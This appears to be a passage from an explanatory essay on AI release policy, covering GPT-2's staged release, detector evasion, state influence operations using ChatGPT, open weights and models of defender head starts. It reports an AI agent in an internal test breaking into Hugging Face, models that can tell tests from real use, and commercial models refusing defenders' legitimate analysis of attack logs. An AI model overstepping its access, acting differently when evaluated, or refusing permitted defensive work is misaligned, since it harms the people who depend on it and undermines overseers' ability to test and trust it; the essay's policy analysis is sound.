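Some people also worry that publication will speed up AI development in general. The framework doesn't cover this, because the readers who benefit would be other AI developers, who may not intend to attack anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude what they call structural risks, such as unemployment or military instability, and the effects of a faster race between AI companies would mostly fall into this category.

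By 2026, the concern was already influencing what companies let others publish. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

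That reason could reflect concern about safety, a wish to protect a commercial lead, or both. Either way, the redactions made oversight harder, because outsiders could not check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

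## GPT-2 as a test case, in 2019 and in later analyses

OpenAI collected evidence throughout its nine-month release of GPT-2, so the model is a good test case for Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Solaiman and colleagues published most of this evidence in OpenAI's November 2019 report. They looked at who might misuse GPT-2, how convincing its text was, and whether software could detect that text. They did not measure how much GPT-2 would add to what propagandists and spammers could already do.

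### Which attackers GPT-2 could help

Solaiman and colleagues sorted likely attackers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- People with little skill or money, who act out of ideology or curiosity.
- People who can program and are willing to build a malicious product, such as a tool that fills websites with spam.
- Well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. Security specialists call these advanced persistent threats.

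The programmers fall in the Goldilocks zone because they could run a model but might not have paid to train one. The least skilled people would have struggled to use the weights, and those who discussed misuse online showed little technical understanding. OpenAI also expected its staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers.

GPT-2 became easier to use during 2019. In May, a programmer named Adam King launched a website where anyone could type a sentence and have GPT-2 continue it. Other people shared programs that connected the model to the discussion sites Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues expected that somebody would eventually build a simple service for producing synthetic text in bulk, and compared it to LOIC, a program that lets unskilled people help flood a website with traffic. The need for a person to check GPT-2's output held such a service back in 2019. Checking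 would have taken up some of the time a spammer saved on writing.

### How convincing readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their early experiments, a person picked the most readable outputs before readers saw them. Readers judged these stories credible about 66 percent of the time when they came from the 355-million-parameter model and about 75 percent of the time when they came from the two larger models. The rate for the larger models was statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. In another group, whose results OpenAI cited in August, 72 percent of readers found GPT-2's articles credible and 83 percent found the real ones credible.

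These results suggest what a propaganda office could do with GPT-2 and an editor. OpenAI was more worried about automation, so in October Kreps and McCain published a follow-up without the editor:

1. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models. All of them continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship.
2. A program removed stray material such as advertisements.
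3. For each model, 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story each. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4.
4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

The averages, which OpenAI cited when it released the full model, rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the 774-million-parameter model, and by another 0.19 points from there to the full model. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

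Relying on the small second increase was sensible once the 774-million-parameter model was public. But the first increase was more than three times as large, and OpenAI had released that model two months before Kreps and McCain published this survey. A developer who compares each new model only with the last one it released can also release a series of models whose small increases add up to a large one.

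A propagandist may need only a few very good stories, and an average score can hide them. With 200 readers per model, 19 gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Kreps and McCain took this as a sign that the full model's best stories were more credible, but a difference of five readers in groups of that size could easily be chance.

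Readers' comments help explain why the scores were so close. Larger models made fewer factual mistakes, but readers often explained mistakes away and cared more about whether a story seemed plausible. One reader, though, objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Some readers suspected fake news, but none commented that a machine had written the story.

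The survey measured credibility on one subject among people who were paid to read. It did not test whether a story changed readers' opinions or would have led them to share it. The follow-up compared the models with one another, not with human propagandists, so it provides little evidence of what an attacker would gain by switching to GPT-2.

### How well software could detect the text

OpenAI's best detector was 95 percent accurate, but its accuracy depended partly on how the attacker generated the text. Some users have GPT-2 choose from all possible words in proportion to their probability, while others limit it to the 40 most likely words. Text generated with this limit is more repetitive and easier for software to recognize.

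OpenAI tested its detectors on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 passages, so a coin toss would score 50 percent.

| Detector | Text from the full GPT-2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word counts | Any word allowed | 74% |
| Simple word counts | 40 likeliest words | 93% |
| RoBERTa, trained on text limited to the 40 likeliest words | 40 likeliest words | About 99% |
| The same RoBERTa detector | Any word allowed | About 50% |
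| RoBERTa, trained on text with a varying limit | Either method | 94% to 96% |

RoBERTa is a language model that fills in missing words and is not designed to write. An attacker could defeat the narrowly trained version of the detector by changing one setting. OpenAI fixed this by training the detector on more varied text, but fine-tuning the generator was harder to counter. In an earlier test, detection accuracy fell to 76 percent after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

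These tests used long passages. Accuracy passed 90 percent only when passages reached around 70 words, and many product reviews and social media comments are shorter than that.

The RoBERTa result also weakens one of the arguments for publishing the weights. Zellers and colleagues had concluded from their work on Grover that the best defense against a text generator is the generator itself. But Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa recognized GPT-2's text better than a detector built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. Defenders therefore needed many samples of GPT-2's text more than they needed the weights, except against fine-tuned versions.

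People were worse than software at detecting generated text, though a tool called GLTR, which highlights improbable words, raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54 to 72 percent. Another team found that restricting the generator to likely words made its text harder for people to detect but easier for software, so an attacker had to choose between fooling people and fooling software.

Solaiman and colleagues expected software that examines only the text to fail eventually, since it could not tell a perfect imitation from human writing. They put more faith in metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address or how quickly somebody types. Large platforms already used such signals, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. This makes GPT-2 less worrying, but it also means these platforms did not need the weights for their main defense.

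### Extremist propaganda

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and prompted each model with the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They then checked whether each model's most distinctive words and subjects matched the ideology of its training texts. These mostly matched after fairly little training. The model trained on right-wing texts generated one passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because its training data included a manifesto that presented opponents' arguments in order to refute them.

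GPT-2 could imitate an ideology, but the researchers had not yet tested whether its propaganda would persuade anyone. They were still planning a survey of experts and ordinary readers. Extremist groups have plenty of their own writing, so it is unclear how much more of it would help them.

Fine-tuning also made the text hard to detect. Grover's detector, which had not seen text from these models, missed most of it. But it hardly ever flagged human writing by mistake, which makes it useful against a group of accounts. Suppose a network posts 1,000 machine-written messages and the detector flags only 20. If it wrongly flags one human message in a thousand, 20 flags are good evidence that the network uses a text generator. The Middlebury sample was small, so the real error rates are uncertain.

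### What OpenAI could see of misuse

Solaiman and colleagues reported "minimal evidence of misuse". OpenAI had monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns, and it had talked to security experts. After the February announcement, some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, and a few made explicit plans. Press coverage probably prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. By November, people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code for doing so.

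This would be the result if GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, if the delay had kept it from people who wanted to misuse it, or if such people were misusing it where OpenAI could not see. OpenAI admitted it could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, and knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The Brown University copy came out in August and Salesforce's CTRL in September, so by November anyone could download a model about as large as the full GPT-2. OpenAI saw no increase in misuse after these releases, which suggests that its delay in releasing the full model was not the main obstacle to misuse. This is only a partial test, because two or three months is a short time to build a spam business.

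Undetected misuse is harder to exclude. Someone selling fake reviews has no reason to announce it on a forum, and the Cornell readers did not recognize machine-written stories. A platform could have run a detector on its old messages and looked for a rise in machine-written text after each stage of the release. OpenAI mostly had forum posts, which are good evidence only that unskilled people did not quickly start using GPT-2.

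### AI-written influence operations in 2025 and 2026

States now use language models much stronger than GPT-2 in influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one about the US-Iran conflict. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both.

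The Russian operators ran a supposed research center whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees, not a language model, seem to have produced much of the center's published research. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also for forged documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

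The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English and to write to editors while posing as seven invented journalists. Around a dozen outlets published almost 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few replies.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6. It gave the Russian campaign a 5, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that few earlier campaigns had scored above 2.

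In 2019, OpenAI predicted misuses including misleading articles, impersonation and faked social media posts, and all three appear in these two campaigns. The forecast was less accurate about why AI would matter. OpenAI worried mainly about volume, but the mass-produced comments had the least effect. The more successful operators used the same methods as propagandists before AI, and used ChatGPT to save some of the work.

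Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had given a reason for this in 2024. As KQED reported, he said that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way. Suppose a campaign costs $10,000, of which $2,000 goes on writing and $8,000 on accounts, staff and contacts. If a model makes the writing free, the same budget pays for a campaign only 25 percent larger, however much text the model can produce.

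More text can still be useful to an operator that already has an outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda website before and after it adopted AI tools. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as before. This is better evidence than the 2019 surveys because it comes from a real propaganda operation. It does not show that the site changed many people's views, and in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

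AI companies can also observe only the operators who use their services. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appeared to be using AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links GoLaxy's public platform to DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek cannot monitor how people use their own copies, so outsiders may learn of such work only through a leak.

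Banning an account does not always stop its owner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before with an operation that Anthropic had exposed.

Machine-written text is now much harder to recognize than GPT-2's was. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases tested. The editors who published the Iranian articles had the same difficulty. Besides the writing style, OpenAI could also examine what the operators had asked ChatGPT to do, which for the Russian operators included reports on wages and hiring. Such records are much closer to the metadata that Solaiman and colleagues recommended than to a text detector.

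None of this shows that releasing GPT-2 was a mistake. The recent campaigns relied on abilities that GPT-2 barely had or lacked, such as editing a draft as instructed. The operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks. OpenAI began reporting on such campaigns in 2024, more than four years after it released the full GPT-2. Keeping GPT-2 private for a few more months would not have prevented them.

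### From staged release to structured access

Later writers used GPT-2 mainly as an example of how to release a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, recommended that outsiders audit models during a staged release. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. OpenAI had chosen its own partners in 2019, so such a board would have made the partners' findings more independent.

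Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that staged release was still recommended, although people had argued about it since GPT-2. She also described how it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

A staged release ends with the developer giving up control, even when nothing leaks. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without ever giving them the weights. Weights are information that anyone can copy, but they are also a tool that a developer can offer as an online service. He compared this to a keycard that opens only some of the rooms in a building.

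Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, the developer might refuse certain requests, check applicants or close the accounts of people who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface in 2020, both for commercial reasons and because of concerns about disinformation.

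His argument against relying on selective publication applies well to GPT-2. Knowing how to build or run a tool has both good and bad uses, and a developer cannot publish just enough for the good ones. Microsoft researchers, for example, published their chatbot DialoGPT without the code that makes it write, because they worried it would produce offensive text. This kept the chatbot from anyone who could not find a substitute for the missing code, but did not limit what everyone else could make it write. OpenAI's decision to release a small GPT-2 first had a similar weakness, because a smaller model writes worse reviews for both honest and dishonest users.

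Structured access also provides a partial equivalent of a software patch, which was missing from the comparison with software disclosure in 2019. If people find a new way to misuse a hosted model, its developer can change the model for everyone at once. This is weaker than a software patch because a banned user can move to another company's model or one with open weights.

One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that regulators or other outside bodies could make the decisions about access.

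### Open weights and marginal risk

By 2023 the argument was about models far more capable than GPT-2. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) weighed the benefits and risks of open weights and looked for other ways to get the benefits. They accepted that openness had served most software and AI well. But they argued that some models likely to appear soon could be dangerous enough for the risks of openness to outweigh its benefits, and that developers should not release the weights of such models, at least at first. Their reasoning extends Shevlane and Dafoe's. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers can publish a fix that most users want to install, but a person who downloaded a model to misuse it would not want to install a safer version.

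*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. It reviews existing research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and finds that in most cases the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. It cites OpenAI's 2019 report as one of the sources for the concern about disinformation.

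Although they reach different conclusions, both papers say that developers cannot take weights back, cannot easily monitor their use, and cannot stop people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. They disagree mostly about what to do while the evidence is poor. Seger and colleagues treat the risk of an irreversible mistake as a reason to wait. Kapoor and colleagues point out that waiting also has drawbacks, because closed models leave a few developers to decide what everyone else's AI may do.

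Offering a model only through a hosted service can also hinder research. Some studies of how models work need the weights, and when companies retire old models, earlier results become impossible to reproduce. Filters can also block legitimate work, such as simulations of online communities in which the model needs to produce the abuse that real people write. Shevlane thought hosted services could meet some of these needs, for example by letting academics test a model's inner workings remotely. But researchers would then depend on the company they were studying.

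Marginal risk can be high even when the evidence for it is weak. Kapoor and colleagues mostly made this distinction, but they did think the risk was low in some cases, such as the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. That judgment is now out of date, since models in 2026 find flaws much faster than maintainers can repair them. They had expected marginal risk to change as models and defenses improved, so the outdated judgment is a problem for their example more than for their method.

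*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the method's six steps. Applying them to the 2019 evidence on GPT-2 gives the following results.

| Step | What OpenAI had by November 2019 |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Four kinds of misuse and three tiers of attackers, but few details of who would do what |
| Assess the risk without the open model | No estimate of how much propaganda or spam people already produced, or at what cost |
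| Assess existing defenses | A description of how platforms use metadata, but no measure of how well it works |
| Show the added risk | Credibility surveys and imitations of extremist writing, but no measure of time or money saved |
| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Detailed tests of detectors, including their failures |
| State the uncertainties | A frank account of what its monitoring could miss |

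OpenAI mostly measured the model and its detectors. It had little evidence about the world into which it was releasing them, which both sides of the argument needed. Solaiman and colleagues recognized part of this gap, writing that a risk analysis should consider how much time and expertise a person needs to produce text of a given quality with and without a model. Researchers could have tested this without much difficulty by asking two groups of people to write fake reviews, giving GPT-2 to one group, and comparing how many acceptable reviews each produced in an hour.

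*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools. A comparison on the day of release is also not enough, because users can fine-tune the model afterwards, and testing has become less reliable now that leading models can often distinguish a test from real use. The framework therefore calls for new evaluations when circumstances change, and for the closest scrutiny of open models that surpass the best closed ones. By a similar standard, the full GPT-2 warranted careful testing in February 2019, when nobody had published a comparable model, but much less by November 2019, when anyone could download CTRL.

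## Mathematical models of how long defenders should have a head start

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and used its judgment to decide how long to wait before each one. By then, economists had developed a method for choosing how long to delay the disclosure of software flaws, and in 2026 two papers adapted it to the release of AI models. One recommends giving defenders a new model almost half a year before everyone else. The other shows that a head start of that length may help defenders very little if they are slow to use it or if attackers soon get a similar model elsewhere.

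### Why a vendor's deadline should be neither zero nor endless

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor that knows this deadline and decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch, but its users suffer much of the damage from attacks, so it typically patches later than would be best for society. A deadline raises the vendor's losses from waiting, because attacks increase once the flaw is public.

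An example with invented numbers illustrates why the best disclosure deadline falls between the very short and the very long. Suppose a patch costs $1 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a rushed patch costs more. Attacks do $400 of damage a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of the damage and chooses the patch date that minimizes its own costs.

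| Policy | Vendor patches after | Cost of the patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 days | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 20-day deadline | 20 days | $50,000 | $8,000 | $58,000 |
| 50-day deadline | 50 days | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| No deadline | 100 days | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor takes 100 days to release a patch because it ignores three quarters of the damage. If the coordinator publishes at once, the vendor hurries, but attackers can use the flaw for 20 days before there is a patch. The 50-day deadline has the lowest total cost. The vendor releases the patch on day 50, because waiting one more day would save it about $400 on the patch but cost it $2,500 in damage. A 20-day deadline is worse than none in this example, even though the vendor meets it.

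In the original model too, the patch sometimes comes out on the day of the deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off the faulty feature, the coordinator should set a shorter deadline. These work-arounds can still raise the total cost, because users who have them can make things worse for those who don't.

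In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) added a hacker who searches for flaws and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. Disclosing a flaw can be the best policy in this model only if the hacker can find new flaws easily. Landolt and colleagues start from this result and expect AI to make the search so easy that attackers will find a flaw whether or not anyone discloses it. Keeping the flaw secret would then no longer give defenders a head start, but an AI laboratory could still give them one by letting them use a better model first.

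### A race with unequal steps

In Landolt and colleagues' model, a laboratory first decides how many weeks to give defenders exclusive access to its new AI model. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three software flaws that neither has found yet. Each can attempt one step a week for 48 weeks, and the chance of success depends on the AI model they are using.

The defender has to:

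1. find the flaw,
2. write a patch,
3. test it,
4. release it, which always succeeds,
5. wait for users to install it.

The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch is out, an attacker who hasn't found the flaw can work backwards from the patch to an exploit. An attack does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more users install it.

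Landolt and colleagues took the speed of installation from the security company Edgescan, which put the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. That is nine weekly rounds, so they assume that one ninth of all systems, or about 11 percent, get the patch each week. Four weeks after the patch is released, 44 percent of systems have it, so an attack does 56 percent of the full damage.

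This calibration is probably too optimistic, because it uses the average patching time as the time the slowest users need. If users patch at a steady pace and the average system takes 63 days, the last one takes about 126 days, and the share of systems patched each week is closer to 0.06.

The chances of success differ by AI model, and the table gives them for three of the five models that Landolt and colleagues compared. A step with a 0.25 chance of success takes four weeks on average, and adding up the times for each step gives the average totals in the last two rows. These totals don't account for the attacker's option of working from the patch.

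| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of finding the flaw, either side | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Weekly chance of writing an exploit | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Weekly chance of writing a patch | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Weekly chance of testing it successfully | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Average time until the attacker has an exploit | 39 weeks | 12 weeks | 7 weeks |
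| Average time until the defender releases a patch | 35 weeks | 13 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides always have the same AI model, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, four upgrades later. The defender's overall result improves only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22 (closer to zero means less damage and expense). Patches and exploits both arrive sooner with the better model, but users install patches no faster than before.

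Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps. But the chance of success at each step matters at least as much. With GPT-4o, the defender releases a patch about a month before the attacker has an exploit, despite the extra steps. With Mythos Preview, the attacker is ahead because the chance of writing an exploit has grown more than sixfold since GPT-4o, while the chance of writing a patch has a little more than tripled.

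When the defender gets a head start by having Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender needs about 10 weeks and the attacker about 12. The defender's result then improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

### Where the 168 days come from

A longer head start protects defenders for longer but makes everyone else wait longer for the model. Landolt and colleagues count each week of waiting as a loss of 0.05 units to the laboratory, a twentieth of the damage from one attack on unpatched systems. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. The attack frequency is then 0.27, compared with 0.34 if everyone gets the model at once.

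Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of waiting without data, by trying a range of values and picking one at which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. A higher cost would shorten the head start, and studying one flaw instead of two halves it to 12 weeks. The researchers accept that their model supports a strategy more than a particular number of days.

AI-simulated experts estimated the weekly chances of success, which nobody measured either. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five roles, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read benchmark results and the developers' own descriptions of their models, then estimated how often each step would succeed.

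To test the result, Landolt and colleagues drew new values at random from the range of the panel's answers and solved the mathematical model again. A head start for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on which new AI model the laboratory was releasing. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the panel consisted of five roles played by one language model. The roles probably share many of its mistakes, so the range of their answers likely understates the uncertainty.

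The results depend most on how well defenders write and test patches, and least on how quickly attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit. A change in that speed led Project Zero to stop waiting 30 days before explaining a patched flaw. In the model, attackers can write an exploit about as easily from a flaw they discover themselves, so being able to exploit patches faster helps them little.

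Two other simplifications make the defender and the attacker stronger than they would be in practice. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and the attacker loses nothing by attacking and never holds back.

### Attackers who get a similar model elsewhere

Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory releases its model. In 2026, attackers did not have to wait that long. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April, and on 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In Anthropic's own comparison, as reported in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new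 model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even so, anyone could have downloaded the model about three weeks before a 168-day head start would have ended.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model around the problem that withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get its capabilities. A government or a rich criminal group might train its own model, steal the weights, train on the outputs of a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary, or download a foreign model. Volunteers who maintain a small software project usually can't do most of these things.

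Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers obtain a good enough substitute at a constant rate of a per year, and that defenders without special access do so at a constant rate of d per year. At rate a, the average wait is 1/a years, and the chance of having a substitute within h years is 1 − e^(−ah), where e is about 2.718. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for a and 0.70 for d, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year under restriction, 61 percent of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of these defenders.

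Commey compares the two groups over the long run by adding up the time each can expect to have the capability, with later years discounted at a rate r. The total is a / (r(a + r)) for attackers and d / (r(d + r)) for defenders. Each total increases with a or d respectively, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders exactly when a is greater than d. With Commey's values and a discount rate of 0.35, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years and defenders 1.90.

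Immediate release most helps those who would otherwise lack access. After one year, it would raise attackers' access by 39 percentage points and defenders' by 50. But if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, release helps attackers more. With a at 0.2 and d at 1.5, it adds 82 points for attackers and only 22 for defenders. This may have been roughly true of GPT-2 when the defender was a large platform that could train its own model.

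Defenders can also lack access to a model that is officially available. In July 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyze more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions, but the services refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on their own computers. Commey points out that nobody knows how often such refusals happen, but this case and Madhavapeddy's similar experience with Claude Fable suggest that restrictions meant for attackers can also slow defenders.

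### Why release can still do more harm

Even if a is greater than d, releasing the model may be the worse choice. Many people would misuse a powerful model if it were free and easy to run, but would never steal or build one. Their substitute rate is close to zero, so release gives them almost all of the capability. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes criminals who had been buying malicious chatbots and stolen access from one another, and who could now download GLM-5.2 to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. However, many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found in real attacks were poor, and most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

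Commey adds a separate penalty because releasing open weights is irreversible. If the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defense, release can strengthen attackers more than defenders even when a is four times d.

A state that already has a substitute loses nothing when a laboratory withholds its model. The case for withholding then depends on whether preventing other misuse and the irreversible losses outweighs denying defenders the model's help.

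Commey compares four policies:

- access only through a service that the developer controls,
- a defender-first window, followed by open weights with safeguards,
- immediate release of open weights with safeguards,
- immediate release of open weights with few restrictions.

Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but they may still deter casual misuse. With the illustrative values, the defender-first window performed slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best window length was 1.72 years, but Commey advises against treating this as a recommendation because it is so close to the two-year maximum allowed in the calculation.

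The best option changes when the model uses other values. Across 2,048 combinations, release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of cases, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of values tested. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases when Commey narrowed the range and in 32.3 percent when he widened it.

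### The chance that defenders finish first

A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders put their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute, and before the public release. Let m be the rate per year at which defenders deploy protection, and t the length of the window in years. Commey's formula for the chance of success is:

m/(m+a) × (1 − e^(−(m+a)t))

The first part is the chance that defenders would deploy before attackers catch up if the window never closed. The second is the chance that defenders deploy, attackers catch up, or both, before the window closes. The table uses Commey's value of 0.95 for a and a window of 0.75 years, or nine months. The values of m and t are illustrative.

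| Deployment rate m | Average time to deploy | Chance of success in nine months | Chance with an unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 60% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 10% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 1% | 2% |
| 0 | Never | 0% | 0% |

GPT-2 belongs near the bottom of the table. OpenAI withheld the largest version for 264 days, almost exactly this long, but nobody had a patch to deploy. As m approaches zero, so does the chance of success, and a longer delay makes almost no difference. Some websites could have installed a detector in that time, so m was perhaps slightly above zero. But the formula treats defenders as fully protected once they have deployed a defense, and the detectors of 2019 provided far less than full protection.

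The formula covers only this kind of protection. A delay can have other benefits, such as the time for research and public discussion that OpenAI wanted.

When attackers catch up quickly, a longer window helps less than faster deployment. If attackers need four months on average (a = 3) and m is 2, a nine-month window succeeds 39 percent of the time. Doubling the window raises this to 40 percent, while doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 57 percent. Commey therefore recommends tying a defender-first window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, as well as to a date.

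### Where the models disagree

| | Arora, Telang and Xu | Landolt and colleagues | Commey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defenders get first | Knowledge of a flaw | A better AI model | A better AI model |
| How attackers catch up | They find the flaw, or someone publishes it | The laboratory releases the model | They obtain a substitute, or the laboratory releases the model |
| How fast defenders act | The vendor decides, under pressure from the deadline | Fixed chances of success, then a fixed rate of installation | A fixed deployment rate |
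| Misuse by people who could not get a substitute | Not included | Not included | Included |

The two AI models differ most on substitutes. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers have to wait for the public release, which is equivalent to setting a to zero in Commey's formula. With m at 2, a 168-day window then has a 60 percent chance of success. If attackers need four months on average to find a substitute, the chance falls to 36 percent. The case for a long head start is therefore much weaker if other developers could soon release substitutes.

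Landolt and colleagues represent the defender's work in more detail than Commey, whose single rate m does not distinguish between delays in finding flaws, testing patches and persuading users to install them. A better AI model can speed up the first two but may do little for the third.

Neither model accounts for deadlines making people work faster, the effect that mattered most to Arora, Telang and Xu. Defenders who know they have six months may take six months, much as vendors did when Google's researchers let them choose the date. If so, both models overstate the benefit of a long window.

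They also leave out overload. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue with limited capacity. If AI finds 100 flaws a month and an organization can fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month, and staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. A better tool for finding flaws would mostly lengthen that organization's queue. Landolt and colleagues' model can't represent this because it includes at most three flaws.

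The models also differ in the laboratory's motives. Landolt and colleagues assume the laboratory weighs all of the defender's losses against its own cost of delay, but they acknowledge that a real laboratory might choose too short a window. Commey sees a risk that a company selling access may restrict a model for longer than is good for society, while one that wants its model to become a standard may release it too soon.

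### Measurements that would help to choose

Researchers have rough evidence on how soon substitutes appear. Epoch AI, a research group, placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of hacking benchmarks. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models match closed models' scores after about eight months, and they cite other estimates of four to seven months. An attacker's delay may differ from these gaps between models. It may be longer if the attacker needs time to get a new model working, or shorter if the attacker has already stolen a comparable one.

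Whether one model can substitute for another also depends on the task. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws, 84.5 percent to 83.8, but scored much lower at building exploits, 54.4 percent to 78.0. GLM-5.3 would therefore have been a substitute for someone who mainly wanted to find flaws, but not for someone who needed finished exploits.

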